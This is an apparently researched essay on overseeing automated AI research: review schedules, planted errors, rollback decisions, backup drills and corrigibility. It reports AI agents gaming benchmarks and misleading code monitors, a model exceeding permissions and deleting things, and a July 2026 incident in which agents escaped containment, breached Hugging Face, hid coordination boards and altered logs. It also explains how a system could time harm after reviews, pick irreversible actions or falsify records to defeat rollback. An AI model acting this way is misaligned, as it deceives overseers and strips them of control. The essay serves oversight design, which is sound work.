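*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full account by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, lists more cheating than the two tricks described earlier. Agents worked out hidden test labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. They also trained models with many random seeds and kept the luckiest. On the coding task, they learned to recognise which language model had written a solution, and which models were usually right. The researchers had worked hard to make the tasks hard to game, but they predicted none of these tricks, and agents found new ones after each fix. Limiting how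 often agents could request a score helped only when the limit was about ten requests in hundreds of hours. The paper gives no overall rate of cheating.

The second experiment, from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), covered ten known faults of language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to train it out of a small model. Each method had about half an hour on one chip. The score was the geometric mean of the improvement on three to five benchmarks, so a method that failed to improve one of them scored zero. A separate test disqualified methods that made the model significantly worse at general tasks.

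For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Most of the improvements appeared in open-ended conversations with Petri, an automated auditing tool, and the methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the faults. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents because they could learn from each score and their best result came from roughly 150 attempts, while the researchers submitted an idea once and got no feedback. Still, starting the agents from the human ideas made no difference, which suggests that the agents needed little guidance on problems of this kind.

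#### How the monitors found cheating

Before each training run, one AI monitor read the code to check whether the method used benchmark data or help from a stronger model. A second monitor compared the code with a description that the agent had to write before it saw any results. If the agent then edited the code, the new version also needed approval. After the run, a third monitor read the agent's full record, including its reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 examined the suspicious cases.

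This process found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In ten it wrote training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the monitor that approved its code. Some cases involved more than one of these. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its fault, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked.

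The true rate could be higher, because 2.4% includes only what the monitors recognised. The agents were also easy to catch. Some described their plans openly in their reasoning, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. *Infinity Machine* (2026) reports that in two of four cases of gaming in another research system, the agents' own reports described the exploit before the operator noticed it in the scores. Reading agents' notes is therefore an easy check for now, but it would stop working if agents learned to leave such remarks out.

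### From scored work to unscored work

The August experiment answers part of the objection. Where good benchmarks exist, agents can work for two days without a person judging each method, and a hidden benchmark gives some protection against results that only look good. But somebody has to choose benchmarks that measure what matters, which is one of the hard judgements in Bowkis and colleagues' argument. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to open-ended research. They also found that methods developed against a single benchmark did not generalise.

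Methods work less reliably the further they are tested from the setting in which they were first scored. According to Anthropic, the agents in the April experiment developed their best method on chat data, and it then scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics and made the coding results worse. The production test of one method then showed no significant gain.

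In August, Claude Sonnet 5 came closer to success at that scale. It spent about 60 hours finding ways to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which then scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten faults. The released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The 65% is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but Sonnet 5 had been optimising the score on this kind of audit, so the result doesn't show how well the model would do on anything else.

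There is little evidence from research without a score, and it is less encouraging. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes an evaluation in which agents worked on the questions behind unpublished conference papers. They did the engineering competently but made little scientific progress, and the original authors rejected both of the resulting papers. Two papers are too few for a firm conclusion, and newer models may do better.

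A laboratory therefore has good reason to set different review intervals for different work. It can leave agents alone for longer when they are improving a score that several hidden tests can confirm. The choice of score and any conclusions about what a result means for safety need human review sooner.

### What happens to reviewers who rarely look

Reviewers who look less often may also become worse at noticing errors. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well, and were worse at reading and debugging code, than those who learned without AI. Researchers at the leading laboratories describe a similar loss. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

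Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of this in public AI projects from 224 organisations by counting human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% for other changes. Over the same period, the median regular contributor's output of code had almost tripled. Multiplying the comment rate by the growth in output suggests that reviewers wrote roughly as many comments as before, or slightly more, across almost three times as much code.

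Fewer comments per line does not necessarily mean that reviewers understand less, since automated tools may now handle the trivial points. Public projects may also differ from commercial laboratories. But the more familiar measure, the share of changes that another person formally reviewed, would not have shown the decline at all. That share stayed at about 80% where there was no sign of AI use, though it was under 30% for accounts that submitted at least 300 changes in a quarter.

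The earlier formula treats d, the chance that a review catches an error, as fixed. If reviewers understand the work less when they see it rarely, d falls and the best review interval changes. Suppose a laboratory reviews every six days because it expects to catch every error, but seeing the work so rarely lowers d to 0.5. The total loss then rises from about 7% of the programme's work to 13%. Reviewers could stay in practice by repeating one experiment in each interval without an agent's help.

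#### Asking people to explain the work

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which an independent auditor picks a piece of work, such as a new training recipe or a finished experiment, and studies it without telling the people responsible. Those people then get short notice of a meeting, which might last up to 90 minutes, where they have to explain the design, how the code behaves, what they found and how the work could fail. They may use AI to find and display files but not to produce answers. The auditor considers what they understood when they approved the work, so cramming beforehand should not count. A failure pauses every release that depends on the work until they have fixed the gap.

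The auditor can't examine everything, so part of the scheme relies on random samples. If a share f of all the work would fail, the chance that n random audits include at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

At a failure rate of 10%, 22 audits have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. Reaching the same chance takes 45 audits at a failure rate of 5%, and nine at 25%. The meetings for 22 audits would take up to 33 hours, and preparing for them would take much longer.

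The calculation assumes that failures are independent. This holds even for clustered failures if the auditor draws each piece of work at random from the whole laboratory, but not if the auditor saves preparation by visiting four teams and examining five or six pieces of work in each. If one team in ten no longer understands any of its work and the rest are fine, the chance of finding a failure falls from 90% to 34%. The calculation also assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognise only half, a true rate of 10% looks like 5%, and the laboratory needs 45 audits for a 90% chance of finding a failure.

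The audits test whether a reviewer would be in a position to notice an error. A pass doesn't show that the work is correct, since people can understand an experiment thoroughly and still share its mistaken assumption.

### Measuring the delay

A laboratory could replace many of the invented numbers in the earlier formulas with its own records. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose that companies randomly sample AI-generated code changes, data analyses and logs of training runs. For each item, the company would record whether a person reviewed it, how much AI helped with the review, what defects people found, how serious they were and when they were found. It would then report the defect rate and the time to discovery for each level of severity.

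Chan and colleagues rate this the most laborious of the oversight measures they recommend to companies. People can usually agree on what counts as a bug in code, but they may disagree about whether a scientific analysis is flawed, and such flaws can take years to surface. Companies may also be reluctant to publish figures that reveal weak oversight.

The defect rate gives an estimate of μ, the average time between errors. The delays show how far back the checkpoints have to go. If a laboratory has recorded n delays and nothing about the process changes, the chance that the next one will be longer than all of them is 1/(n + 1). With 22 delays, as in Wu's system, that is about 1 in 23. To reduce that chance to 1 in 100, the laboratory needs 99 recorded delays. Until then, it should keep checkpoints for considerably longer than the longest delay so far.

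It helps to count how many reviews an error survives as well as how many days, because a laboratory that moves from weekly to monthly review will see errors last more days even if its reviewers are just as good. Delays recorded by young programmes need some caution, since a programme that has run for three months can't have recorded a four-month delay.

### Planting errors on purpose

Error records contain only the errors that somebody found. A laboratory can estimate how many were missed by planting some errors, a method that software engineers have used since the 1970s. Suppose it plants 40, and a review finds 30 of them along with 12 real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the review found about three quarters of the real errors, so there were about 16 and about four were missed.

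The same test also estimates d, here at 0.75. With the values used earlier (a review that takes 0.2 days, an error every 90 days and no lasting damage), the best interval is 4.6 days, and the copies must go back about 19 days to keep the risk of losing the last clean one below 1%. Forty planted errors give an imprecise estimate, and d could easily be 0.6. The best interval would then be 3.9 days and the copies would have to go back 24 days, so even a rough estimate is useful.

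A second review of the same material shows whether repeated reviews are independent. Suppose ten planted errors remain after the first review. If the second finds seven or eight of them, more reviews will eventually find nearly all the errors. If it finds only one, the reviewers probably can't detect the others, and the laboratory needs different reviewers or a different method.

Planted faults can also test the automatic alarms. A fault planted to test a new check failed to set it off, which led Wu to discover that 67 of the system's checks had been running empty code for months and reporting success. Chan and colleagues propose a more demanding test, in which a company instructs an AI agent to sabotage experiments in a copy of the company's research environment and measures how often its oversight catches the agent. This shows whether the company would notice sabotage, but not how likely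 an agent is to attempt it without instructions.

Checkpoints make it fairly safe to test reviewers with planted errors. The laboratory can restore a recent checkpoint on separate machines, plant the errors there and mix the results into the material for the next review. It can delete that copy afterwards, and the real agents never build on the false results. Someone outside the review has to keep the list of planted errors.

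The main weakness of testing review with planted errors is that people plant only errors they can think of. Queen and colleagues' AI auditor scored 96.5% on planted errors, using a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. If Bowkis and colleagues are right that training leaves behind the errors that reviewers overlook, real errors will be harder to find than planted ones. A laboratory can make the test harder by planting errors that once took its own reviewers a long time to find, changed enough that nobody recognises them.

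## Deciding to discard work and carrying it out

When a reviewer finds a real error, somebody has to choose between returning to an earlier checkpoint and carrying on. The longer the interval between reviews, the more sound work a rollback discards.

### What going back costs

Suppose a reviewer suspects an error but isn't certain. Let p be the chance that it is real and serious, h the cost of leaving it in place, W the work done since the last clean checkpoint, and K the effort of restoring and checking that copy, all in days of the programme's work. If the error is real, a share v of the work is still sound. Going back then costs K + (1 − p)W + pvW on average, and carrying on costs ph, so going back is better when

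p > (K + W) / (h + (1 − v)W).

The table uses invented values: K = 0.1, h = 20 and v = 0.5.

| Work since the last clean checkpoint | Chance of a real error that justifies going back |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.7% |
| 1 day | 5% |
| 1 week | 30% |
| 30 days | 86% |

An agent as fast as Karpathy's runs about 15 experiments in an hour, and a laboratory can discard that much work on suspicion alone. In a week it runs about 2,450, and the laboratory would need real evidence of a problem to discard them all. After about 40 days, a full rollback would not be justified even if the laboratory were certain of a problem, and it would have to remove the affected results selectively or repair the damage some other way.

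The table holds h constant, although an error does more harm as other results come to depend on it. If h grows by one day for every day that passes, the threshold still rises, reaching 23% after a week and 46% after 30 days. Archiving the discarded work lowers it again.

The formula leaves out what the laboratory has already spent, because neither choice recovers it. It includes W only because someone would have to redo the sound part of the work if it were discarded.

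### A rollback that took five days

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday, staff could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) to limit the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the old version back overnight, and The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that paying users were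 due to follow later on Tuesday.

Some expert testers had said before the launch that the model "felt" slightly off. But the standard evaluations looked good, a small trial group of users liked the update, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on these results and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision. It thinks several changes that had each looked beneficial alone combined badly. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favour agreeable answers.

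Decisions to discard work are rarely easier than this one. The previous version had been running a few days earlier, users were complaining in public, and OpenAI lost little besides the update by going back. Even so, five days passed between the update reaching its first users and the rollback reaching its last, and OpenAI could not undo the advice people had received in the meantime.

### Training runs with a grading error

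In 2026, developers disclosed an error that was much more expensive to undo. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. If the program that scores the model during training has access to the reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well, which makes the reasoning weaker evidence of what the model is doing.

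Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (7 April 2026) disclosed that a technical error had exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the scoring code in about 8% of its reinforcement-learning episodes (scored practice attempts). These episodes covered office work, operating a computer through its screen, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic was uncertain how much the error had changed the reasoning of the final Mythos Preview model, and its discussion of the error does not mention retraining. Staff were already using Mythos Preview heavily, and some customers had access to it.

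The problem then came back. The share was 7.8% for Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 put it at roughly 0.1%. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 described the share as "a small fraction of episodes". By August, according to the investment platform Webull, Anthropic estimated it at no less than 2.7% for those two models and was aiming for less than 0.1% in future.

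OpenAI found a similar error when it ran a new automatic scan for this kind of mistake on past training. The faulty grader had scored 1.5% of the attempts in the affected training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research assessed a draft of OpenAI's account in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. OpenAI had found no measurable difference between the scores of graders that saw the reasoning and graders that didn't. Its measure of how much a model's reasoning reveals had also stayed fairly constant. OpenAI reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant to check and again saw no effect, but it did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

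Redwood Research thinks this evidence removes about 80% of the extra worry. To explain the rest, the reviewer gives the example of a model that mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts and gets a lower score only in those. That would be 15 attempts in a million, though the review gives a figure ten times too high. The model might learn to stop mentioning the wish, and OpenAI's measure wouldn't change. The reviewer puts the chance that the training suppressed something of this kind at perhaps 3%.

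With a probability that low and a whole training run to repeat, most laboratories applying the formula would also carry on, unless they thought the harm would be enormous. So the decision not to retrain these models is defensible. But a laboratory that relies on rollback should worry about how much training would have had to be repeated by the time Anthropic disclosed its error. At least three models had the error by then, and because new models learn partly from the transcripts of older ones, a clean restart might mean retraining several generations.

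Finding the error sooner would have taken little work. Another essay from Redwood Research, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, suggests that someone could have read exactly what the scoring code received in 100 random episodes. With 8% of episodes affected, a sample of that size would include at least one of them 99.98% of the time. The same check would probably have missed a previous error in Opus 4.6, which affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, because the sample would have had at most a 1% chance of including one. For rare errors, the essay proposes an automatic test that alters the reasoning in random episodes, and nothing else, and checks whether the score changes. The essay says that its account of Anthropic's internal processes is a guess, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on that account.

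Anthropic did redo work when redoing it took few resources. In June 2026 it repeated an evaluation in which a model tries to make a small language model train faster. Earlier runs had used whatever processor was available, so differences between processors had affected all the earlier comparisons between models. Anthropic fixed the processor type and ran about 30 trials on each of ten models. Mythos Preview's score rose from 42 to 61, and Sonnet 4.6's rose from 22 to 36.

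### Why people hold on to failing work

People tend to continue with something because of what they have already put into it. In 1985 Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer asked people to imagine running an airline company that could spend $1 million on developing a plane invisible to radar, after a competitor had brought out a better one. When the company had already spent $9 million of a $10 million budget on the plane, 85% of respondents would spend the last million. When it had spent nothing on the idea, only 17% would.

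They also ran an experiment with real money, in which sixty people buying season tickets at a university theatre were randomly charged either the full price or one of two reduced prices. In the first half of the season, those who had paid full price went to 4.1 plays on average, compared with 3.3 in each of the other groups. This moderate effect wore off in the second half, when the groups did not differ significantly.

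Responsibility for the original choice also seems to matter. Barry Staw (1976) had 240 business students divide $20 million of research money between two parts of a company. Students who had chosen the failing part in an earlier round gave it about $13 million, while those who inherited that choice from someone else gave it a little over $9 million.

Not every experiment finds the effect. Daniel Friedman and colleagues (2007) had people play a computer game in which they paid to reach an island and then decided how long to dig for treasure there. Those who had paid more stayed only slightly longer, and not consistently. The players made repeated decisions with quick feedback, which resembles an autoresearch loop more than the choice of a research direction. None of these studies involved automated research. People may well feel less attached to experiments that agents ran, but a person still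 chose the direction, and Staw's result suggests that this person should not decide alone whether to abandon it.

Competition is a better reason than sunk costs to hesitate before discarding work, because lost time matters in a race. If a close rival makes each lost day twice as harmful, the threshold for discarding a week's work rises from 30% to 53%. Competition also puts pressure on commitments to pause. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic softened an earlier commitment to pause development, and that some of its investors wanted its chief executive to talk less about the dangers of AI. OpenAI did pause parts of its work on the model Astra, so commercial pressure doesn't always prevent a pause.

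### Deciding before the error happens

A laboratory can write down in advance which findings lead to a rollback. In an experiment by Simonson and Staw (1992), people put less money into a failing product if they had set a minimum target beforehand. A usable rollback trigger specifies an observable finding, the checkpoint to return to, the person who acts and a deadline. For example, if anyone finds test answers in the training data, the person on call has four hours to restore the last checkpoint without them, unless a named colleague outside the team objects in writing.

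In the GPT-4o case, a trigger based on the evaluations or the user trial would have let the update through, since both looked good. A rule that any expert tester's unexplained objection blocks a release would have stopped it, but would also cause some false alarms. OpenAI has since committed to something close to this rule, saying it will block launches on qualitative signals even when the numbers look good.

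For the grading error, a limit such as Anthropic's 0.1% only works as a trigger if the laboratory also decides what happens to a run that exceeds it. Retraining every such model would be excessive. The default might instead be to repeat a short part of the training without the error and compare the two models before anyone outside the test team uses the original. People who might give in to deadline pressure should not be able to change the limit, or they will loosen it when runs start to exceed it.

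#### Who decides

Evidence from banks supports giving the decision to discard work to someone who does not own it. Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput (1997) followed 132 Californian banks for nine years and found that after senior managers left, the banks set aside more money for bad loans and wrote more of them off. New managers also have a reason to blame their predecessors, so some of those write-offs may have been premature. An archive limits the damage from discarding research too early, because the team can ask for its results back.

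OpenAI kept the scale of its reinforcement learning confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether 1.5% of the training was a little or a great deal. Redwood Research considers the scale the most important fact missing from the company's account. Redwood thinks the account would convince a reader who trusts OpenAI, but not one who assumes the company chose its evidence selectively. An internal reviewer with full access and no stake in the release date would be better placed to judge than either reader.

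#### A budget for discarded work

People will avoid rollbacks if every one looks like a failure, so a laboratory can plan for some lost work. In the earlier example with reliable reviews every six days and an error every 90 days, each error destroys three days' work on average. Setting aside six days a quarter would cover the losses in about 84% of quarters, assuming that errors arrive independently and rolling back leaves no other damage.

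An unused budget is also informative. At that error rate, the chance of three quarters in a row without an error is only 5%, so a laboratory that has discarded nothing for nine months should ask whether its agents have improved or its reviewers have stopped looking for errors.

### Repairing forward

Instead of going back to an earlier state, developers can correct the current one. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview when early internal users saw the model exceed its permissions and delete things to get around obstacles. The company added training tasks that provoke such behaviour and penalise it. In some of these tasks, the model starts after it has already misbehaved, and has to admit this and avoid making matters worse.

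A repair may remove the symptom that exposed a problem without fixing the problem itself. Anthropic tries to avoid this by keeping three sets of material separate. Staff turn the observed problem into a simple test and try fixes against it. They take the training data for the fix from different situations. They keep the monitoring and audits that found the problem out of the process entirely, so these can still show whether the fix worked. Anthropic also tries to establish the cause first, which is slow. The correction for models that attempted blackmail in test scenarios took several months.

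This kind of repair suits an error with a known cause and an independent test. It suited another problem in Mythos 5. Webull reports that a bug in the training data taught the model some bad behaviours it was only supposed to flag, and that Anthropic noticed during training. The repair is poorly suited to the exposed reasoning, because the possible damage is that the model no longer mentions certain things, and more training can't easily show whether it would otherwise have mentioned them. In that case the laboratory needs an older copy of the model for comparison, even if it never returns to that copy.

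The two approaches also work together. OpenAI's change to the system prompt took effect within hours, while the full rollback took a day.

### Backups that nobody had restored

A laboratory that decides to go back to an earlier checkpoint may find that it can't. On 31 January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, was trying to repair a standby copy of the company's main database. He meant to empty the standby's data directory but ran the deletion command on the live server. He stopped it within a second or two, but by then only about 4.5 of 300 gigabytes were left.

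GitLab later reported that its nightly backups did not exist. The backup program was for an older version of the database and had been failing, and the mail system had rejected the messages that should have warned the staff. Nobody had switched on disk snapshots for the database servers. GitLab recovered using a snapshot that an engineer had happened to take by hand about six hours earlier, for a test. Copying it back took around 18 hours because it was on slow disks. GitLab lost six hours of changes, including about 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts, but the code was stored elsewhere and survived. The company concluded that the backups were missing because nobody was responsible for testing them.

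The first attempt to restore the database would have revealed each of these faults. Nine years later, Wu's system had the same kind of fault, a backup that failed for 60 days. Large computing operations therefore now rehearse recovery. Since 2006, Google has run company-wide exercises in which staff deliberately break systems and practise recovering them. Operators usually set two targets beforehand, a recovery time objective (how long restoring may take) and a recovery point objective (how much recent work may be lost), and measure each exercise against them.

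### A drill for a research programme

The following procedure adapts those exercises to automated research. It is a suggestion, and no laboratory has published results from one like it.

1. Someone outside the programme picks a past date at random, anywhere within the period that the copies have to cover (24 days in one of the earlier examples), and invents an error that began just after it.
2. Engineers prepare separate machines with no outside connections and only test credentials, so that restored agents can't repeat outside actions.
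3. The organiser reports the error to whoever is on call and starts a clock. The person with authority to roll back decides as they would in a real case, using the written triggers.
4. An engineer who did not write the recovery instructions follows them, without help from the agents.
5. A program compares the restored code, data, settings, agent contexts, notes and model weights with the hashes recorded when the copy was made.
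6. The engineer repeats a short experiment with a known score, and resumes a training run for a few hundred steps to see whether the loss follows the original curve.
7. Two people look for anything that postdates the checkpoint, first in the restored copy and then in the outside world.
8. The team fixes what went wrong and repeats the steps that failed.

| What to measure | How | What a poor result may mean |
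|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | From the report to the order to roll back | Unclear triggers, or nobody with authority available |
| Time to restore | From the order to the first correct test score | Slow storage, or instructions that are out of date |
| Share of state recovered | Items that match their recorded hashes, divided by all items on the list | Something was never in the checkpoint |
| Work lost | Time between the newest clean copy and the start of the error | Copies too far apart |
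| Leftover effects | Number of later notes, cached text, scheduled jobs, rented machines and sent messages still in place | Gaps in the dependency record or the outbox |

The time to decide needs its own row because deciding can easily take longer than everything else. OpenAI took four days from the start of the rollout to begin the rollback, then a day to restore GPT-4o. Interpreting the share of state recovered takes some judgement, because a copy can match on 99.9% of its items and still be useless if the missing item is the optimiser's step count. For this reason, the drill also includes running an experiment.

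A few successful drills are weak evidence that a rollback will work. After 12 monthly drills without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22% (at the usual 95% confidence level). After 100 automatic nightly restores without a failure, that upper limit is 3%. But automatic restores don't test whether anyone is willing to order a rollback, so a laboratory also needs the monthly drills, and it should sometimes choose a rollback date that would make the team lose a month of good results.

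## AI systems that can anticipate or obstruct a rollback

A recovery drill assumes that the agents won't interfere with it. The earlier calculations similarly treated errors as accidents that happen at a steady rate, whether or not anyone is watching. A system with its own aims could choose when to do harm, what kind of harm to do, and what evidence to leave. Being set on finishing its research would be motive enough, even without hostility towards people, if a rollback would destroy a month of that work.

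### Choosing the moment

A system that knows the review schedule can start causing harm just after a review, so the harm goes unseen for the whole interval S instead of half of it on average. If each review has an independent chance d of catching the problem, the harm lasts S/d days on average instead of S(1/d − 1/2). In the earlier example with reliable reviews and no lasting damage, the best interval falls from 6.0 days to 4.2.

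The benefit of unpredictable reviews is limited to a chance of interrupting a short action. If the gaps vary at random but still average six days, a system that acts just after a review still has six days on average before the next one. With reviews exactly six days apart, a system could always fit the two-day theft of model weights described earlier between them. If a review is equally likely at any moment, the chance that one falls within those two days is 1 − e^(−2/6), or 28%, but about one gap in seven is longer than 12 days. Regular reviews with a few unannounced ones in between avoid these very long gaps.

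A system could also wait out the reviews by choosing faults that are hard to catch. The earlier estimate that the laboratory should keep copies going back 24 days assumed that each of seven reviews catches half of the remaining errors. If each review caught only a tenth of the remaining faults, 48% would survive all seven, and by then the laboratory would have deleted its last clean copy.

### Choosing what cannot be undone

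Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of agents' actions in ordinary traffic are irreversible. If accidents are spread evenly over all actions, about one harmful action in 125 is irreversible. But a system that anticipated a rollback and acted to preserve its effects would choose irreversible actions, so they could make up as much as 100% of its harmful actions.

Suppose accidents do lasting damage equal to 0.08 days' work for each day they go undetected. If a system's choices made the damage 125 times worse, or 10 days' work per day, the best interval between reviews would fall from 5.8 days to 1.8. If the system also started doing the damage just after each review, the best interval would fall to 1.3 days. These values are invented, and the formula is only a rough guide here because it assumes a constant error rate, which a system that adapts to the schedule doesn't have.

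If the laboratory holds every action it classifies as irreversible for approval, the system can exploit only the irreversible actions that the laboratory has misclassified as reversible. An accident would rarely involve one of these actions, but a system searching for them would need to find only one.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes separate arguments about reversible threats, irreversible threats and diffuse sandbagging (deliberately doing slightly poor work across many tasks). Sandbagging is a problem for rollback because people could redo any of the work but have no particular reason to. The company considers catastrophic harm from each of the three "likely to be mitigated" when the misalignment is known or appears only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to be when it is unknown and pervasive.

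### Changing the record

Storing backups where the agents have no permission to change them protects against both accidental and deliberate deletion, as long as the permissions hold. But a system could still undermine a rollback if it could change the logs that people use to choose which backup to restore. If a fault began on Tuesday and the system changes the logged date to Thursday, the laboratory may restore Wednesday's copy, which contains the fault. Logs therefore need the same protection as backups, and engineers should test the restored copy for the fault instead of relying on the logged date.

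### Why a system might protect its work

Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept correction, including being stopped, changed or rolled back. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and colleagues say a system should let its developers change it or switch it off, and should not deceive or manipulate them. It should also repair broken safety mechanisms, or at least report them, and pass these properties on to any system it builds. A corrigible research agent would therefore report a failing backup and would not train a successor that resists correction.

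An agent that values only finished results has a reason to resist correction, even if it does not care about its own survival, because it expects to produce fewer results if someone discards a week of its work. If it aims for a high benchmark score, leaked test answers help it, so it has a reason to stop a researcher from removing them.

One fix is to reward the agent for accepting a rollback, but the size of the reward is hard to get right. If finishing is worth 10 to the agent and a rollback is worth 4, the agent gains by preventing a rollback, whereas if a rollback is worth 12, it gains by making mistakes that provoke one. Soares and colleagues examined a way of making the two outcomes equally valuable to the agent. This removes both incentives, but it also leaves the agent with no reason to spend even an hour repairing a broken backup. None of the proposals they examined met all their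 requirements.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and colleagues, describes a situation in which a system does have a reason to accept correction. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. The action is worth u to the person. The robot wants what the person wants, but it isn't sure what u is. Acting at once is worth E[u] on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person allows the action only when u is positive, waiting is worth

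E[max(u, 0)],

which is never less than either alternative. It is strictly more whenever the robot thinks that u could be positive or negative.

To apply this to a rollback, suppose an agent thinks there is a 60% chance that keeping last week's work is worth 10 relative to rolling it back, and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Keeping the work without asking is worth 2 on average, and letting a perfect reviewer decide is worth 6. If the reviewer decides wrongly a fraction e of the time, asking is worth 6 − 10e, so the agent should ask as long as e is below 40%. But if the agent is 99% sure that the work is good, it should ask only if the reviewer is wrong less than 1% of the time. An agent that fully shared the laboratory's aims could therefore have a reason to bypass a hurried reviewer, and its confidence might be mistaken.

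The game also assumes that the agent shares the person's goals. If the agent instead valued its research for its own sake, a reviewer's objection would give it no reason to stop.

### Training a system to accept correction

These reasons to resist depend on the system's goal, and developers can try to train a different goal. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose that a model's only overriding goal should be to help designated people understand, correct and control it. Such a model would keep itself running only to serve those people, so it would have no reason to keep running once they told it to shut down.

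In one of their examples, an agent finds a refrigerator door open and doesn't know whether somebody left it open on purpose. It closes the door and reports this, because people can reopen the door later but can't restore spoiled food. A research agent with this habit would prefer actions that a rollback can undo, which is the opposite of the selection described above.

Potham and Harms also suggest that corrigibility could reinforce itself, since a nearly corrigible model would help people fix its remaining flaws. This is still a hypothesis, as their paper is a research plan without results. They propose to test, among other things, whether a model's obedience is genuine or faked. A fully corrigible model would also obey harmful orders. In their training text, an agent that refuses an order to write Holocaust denial counts as insufficiently corrigible. They therefore also call for technical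 limits on what anyone can order and for rules about who may control such a model.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI left the environment meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release. The agents were taking a computer-security test with 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. The agents were looking for answers and for ways to satisfy the scoring program, and neither OpenAI nor the outside investigators describe an attempt to escape human control for its own sake. This fits the worry of Soares and colleagues, since the agents' determination to finish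 a task was enough to cause serious trouble.

OpenAI's cleanup of a shared internal service shows that a rollback may need to include the model as well as the service. Since May, agents that were supposed to work separately had been using the service to leave each other messages. They overloaded it in early July, and staff rebuilt it, which erased the messages but left the research model unchanged. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had created a new message board. According to OpenAI's technical report, the research model had been in training while the earlier board existed.

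On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Replacing the first model would not have prevented this, because the material was in the environment. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down everything that used models from the research model's family and secured the weights. On 29 July, it found another checkpoint and shut it down.

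Much of the delay came from failing to act on warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team had seen an agent using the message board about a month before a security alert on 27 June. Staff traced that alert to the board but decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it. OpenAI was not running the monitors that read agents' reasoning on these tests. It later tried the current version on the records and found the monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

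*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and Redwood Research found in about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from 7 to 13 July. The agents also altered some logs of their own work that were within their reach, but the investigators did not see them alter the authoritative record. The agents were mostly trying to hide cheating from the automatic scorer and only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Keeping the authoritative record separate therefore worked that week. The investigation did not cover the following week, when agents gained much wider access to OpenAI's own systems.

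Some agents deliberately ended their own runs to gather information for the others, which is hard to explain as self-preservation. The group's shared notes and access remained available after any single agent stopped, so stopping or restoring one agent would have achieved little while the board remained.

Some agents, however, read the board and refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical". Another had doubts but went ahead after a fellow agent posted an approval it had no authority to give. OpenAI later found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test can fall more than a hundredfold when a model runs with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. Whether an agent respects limits therefore depends heavily on its setting, and a research programme may lack the safeguards of a public product.

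### Tests in weakened sandboxes

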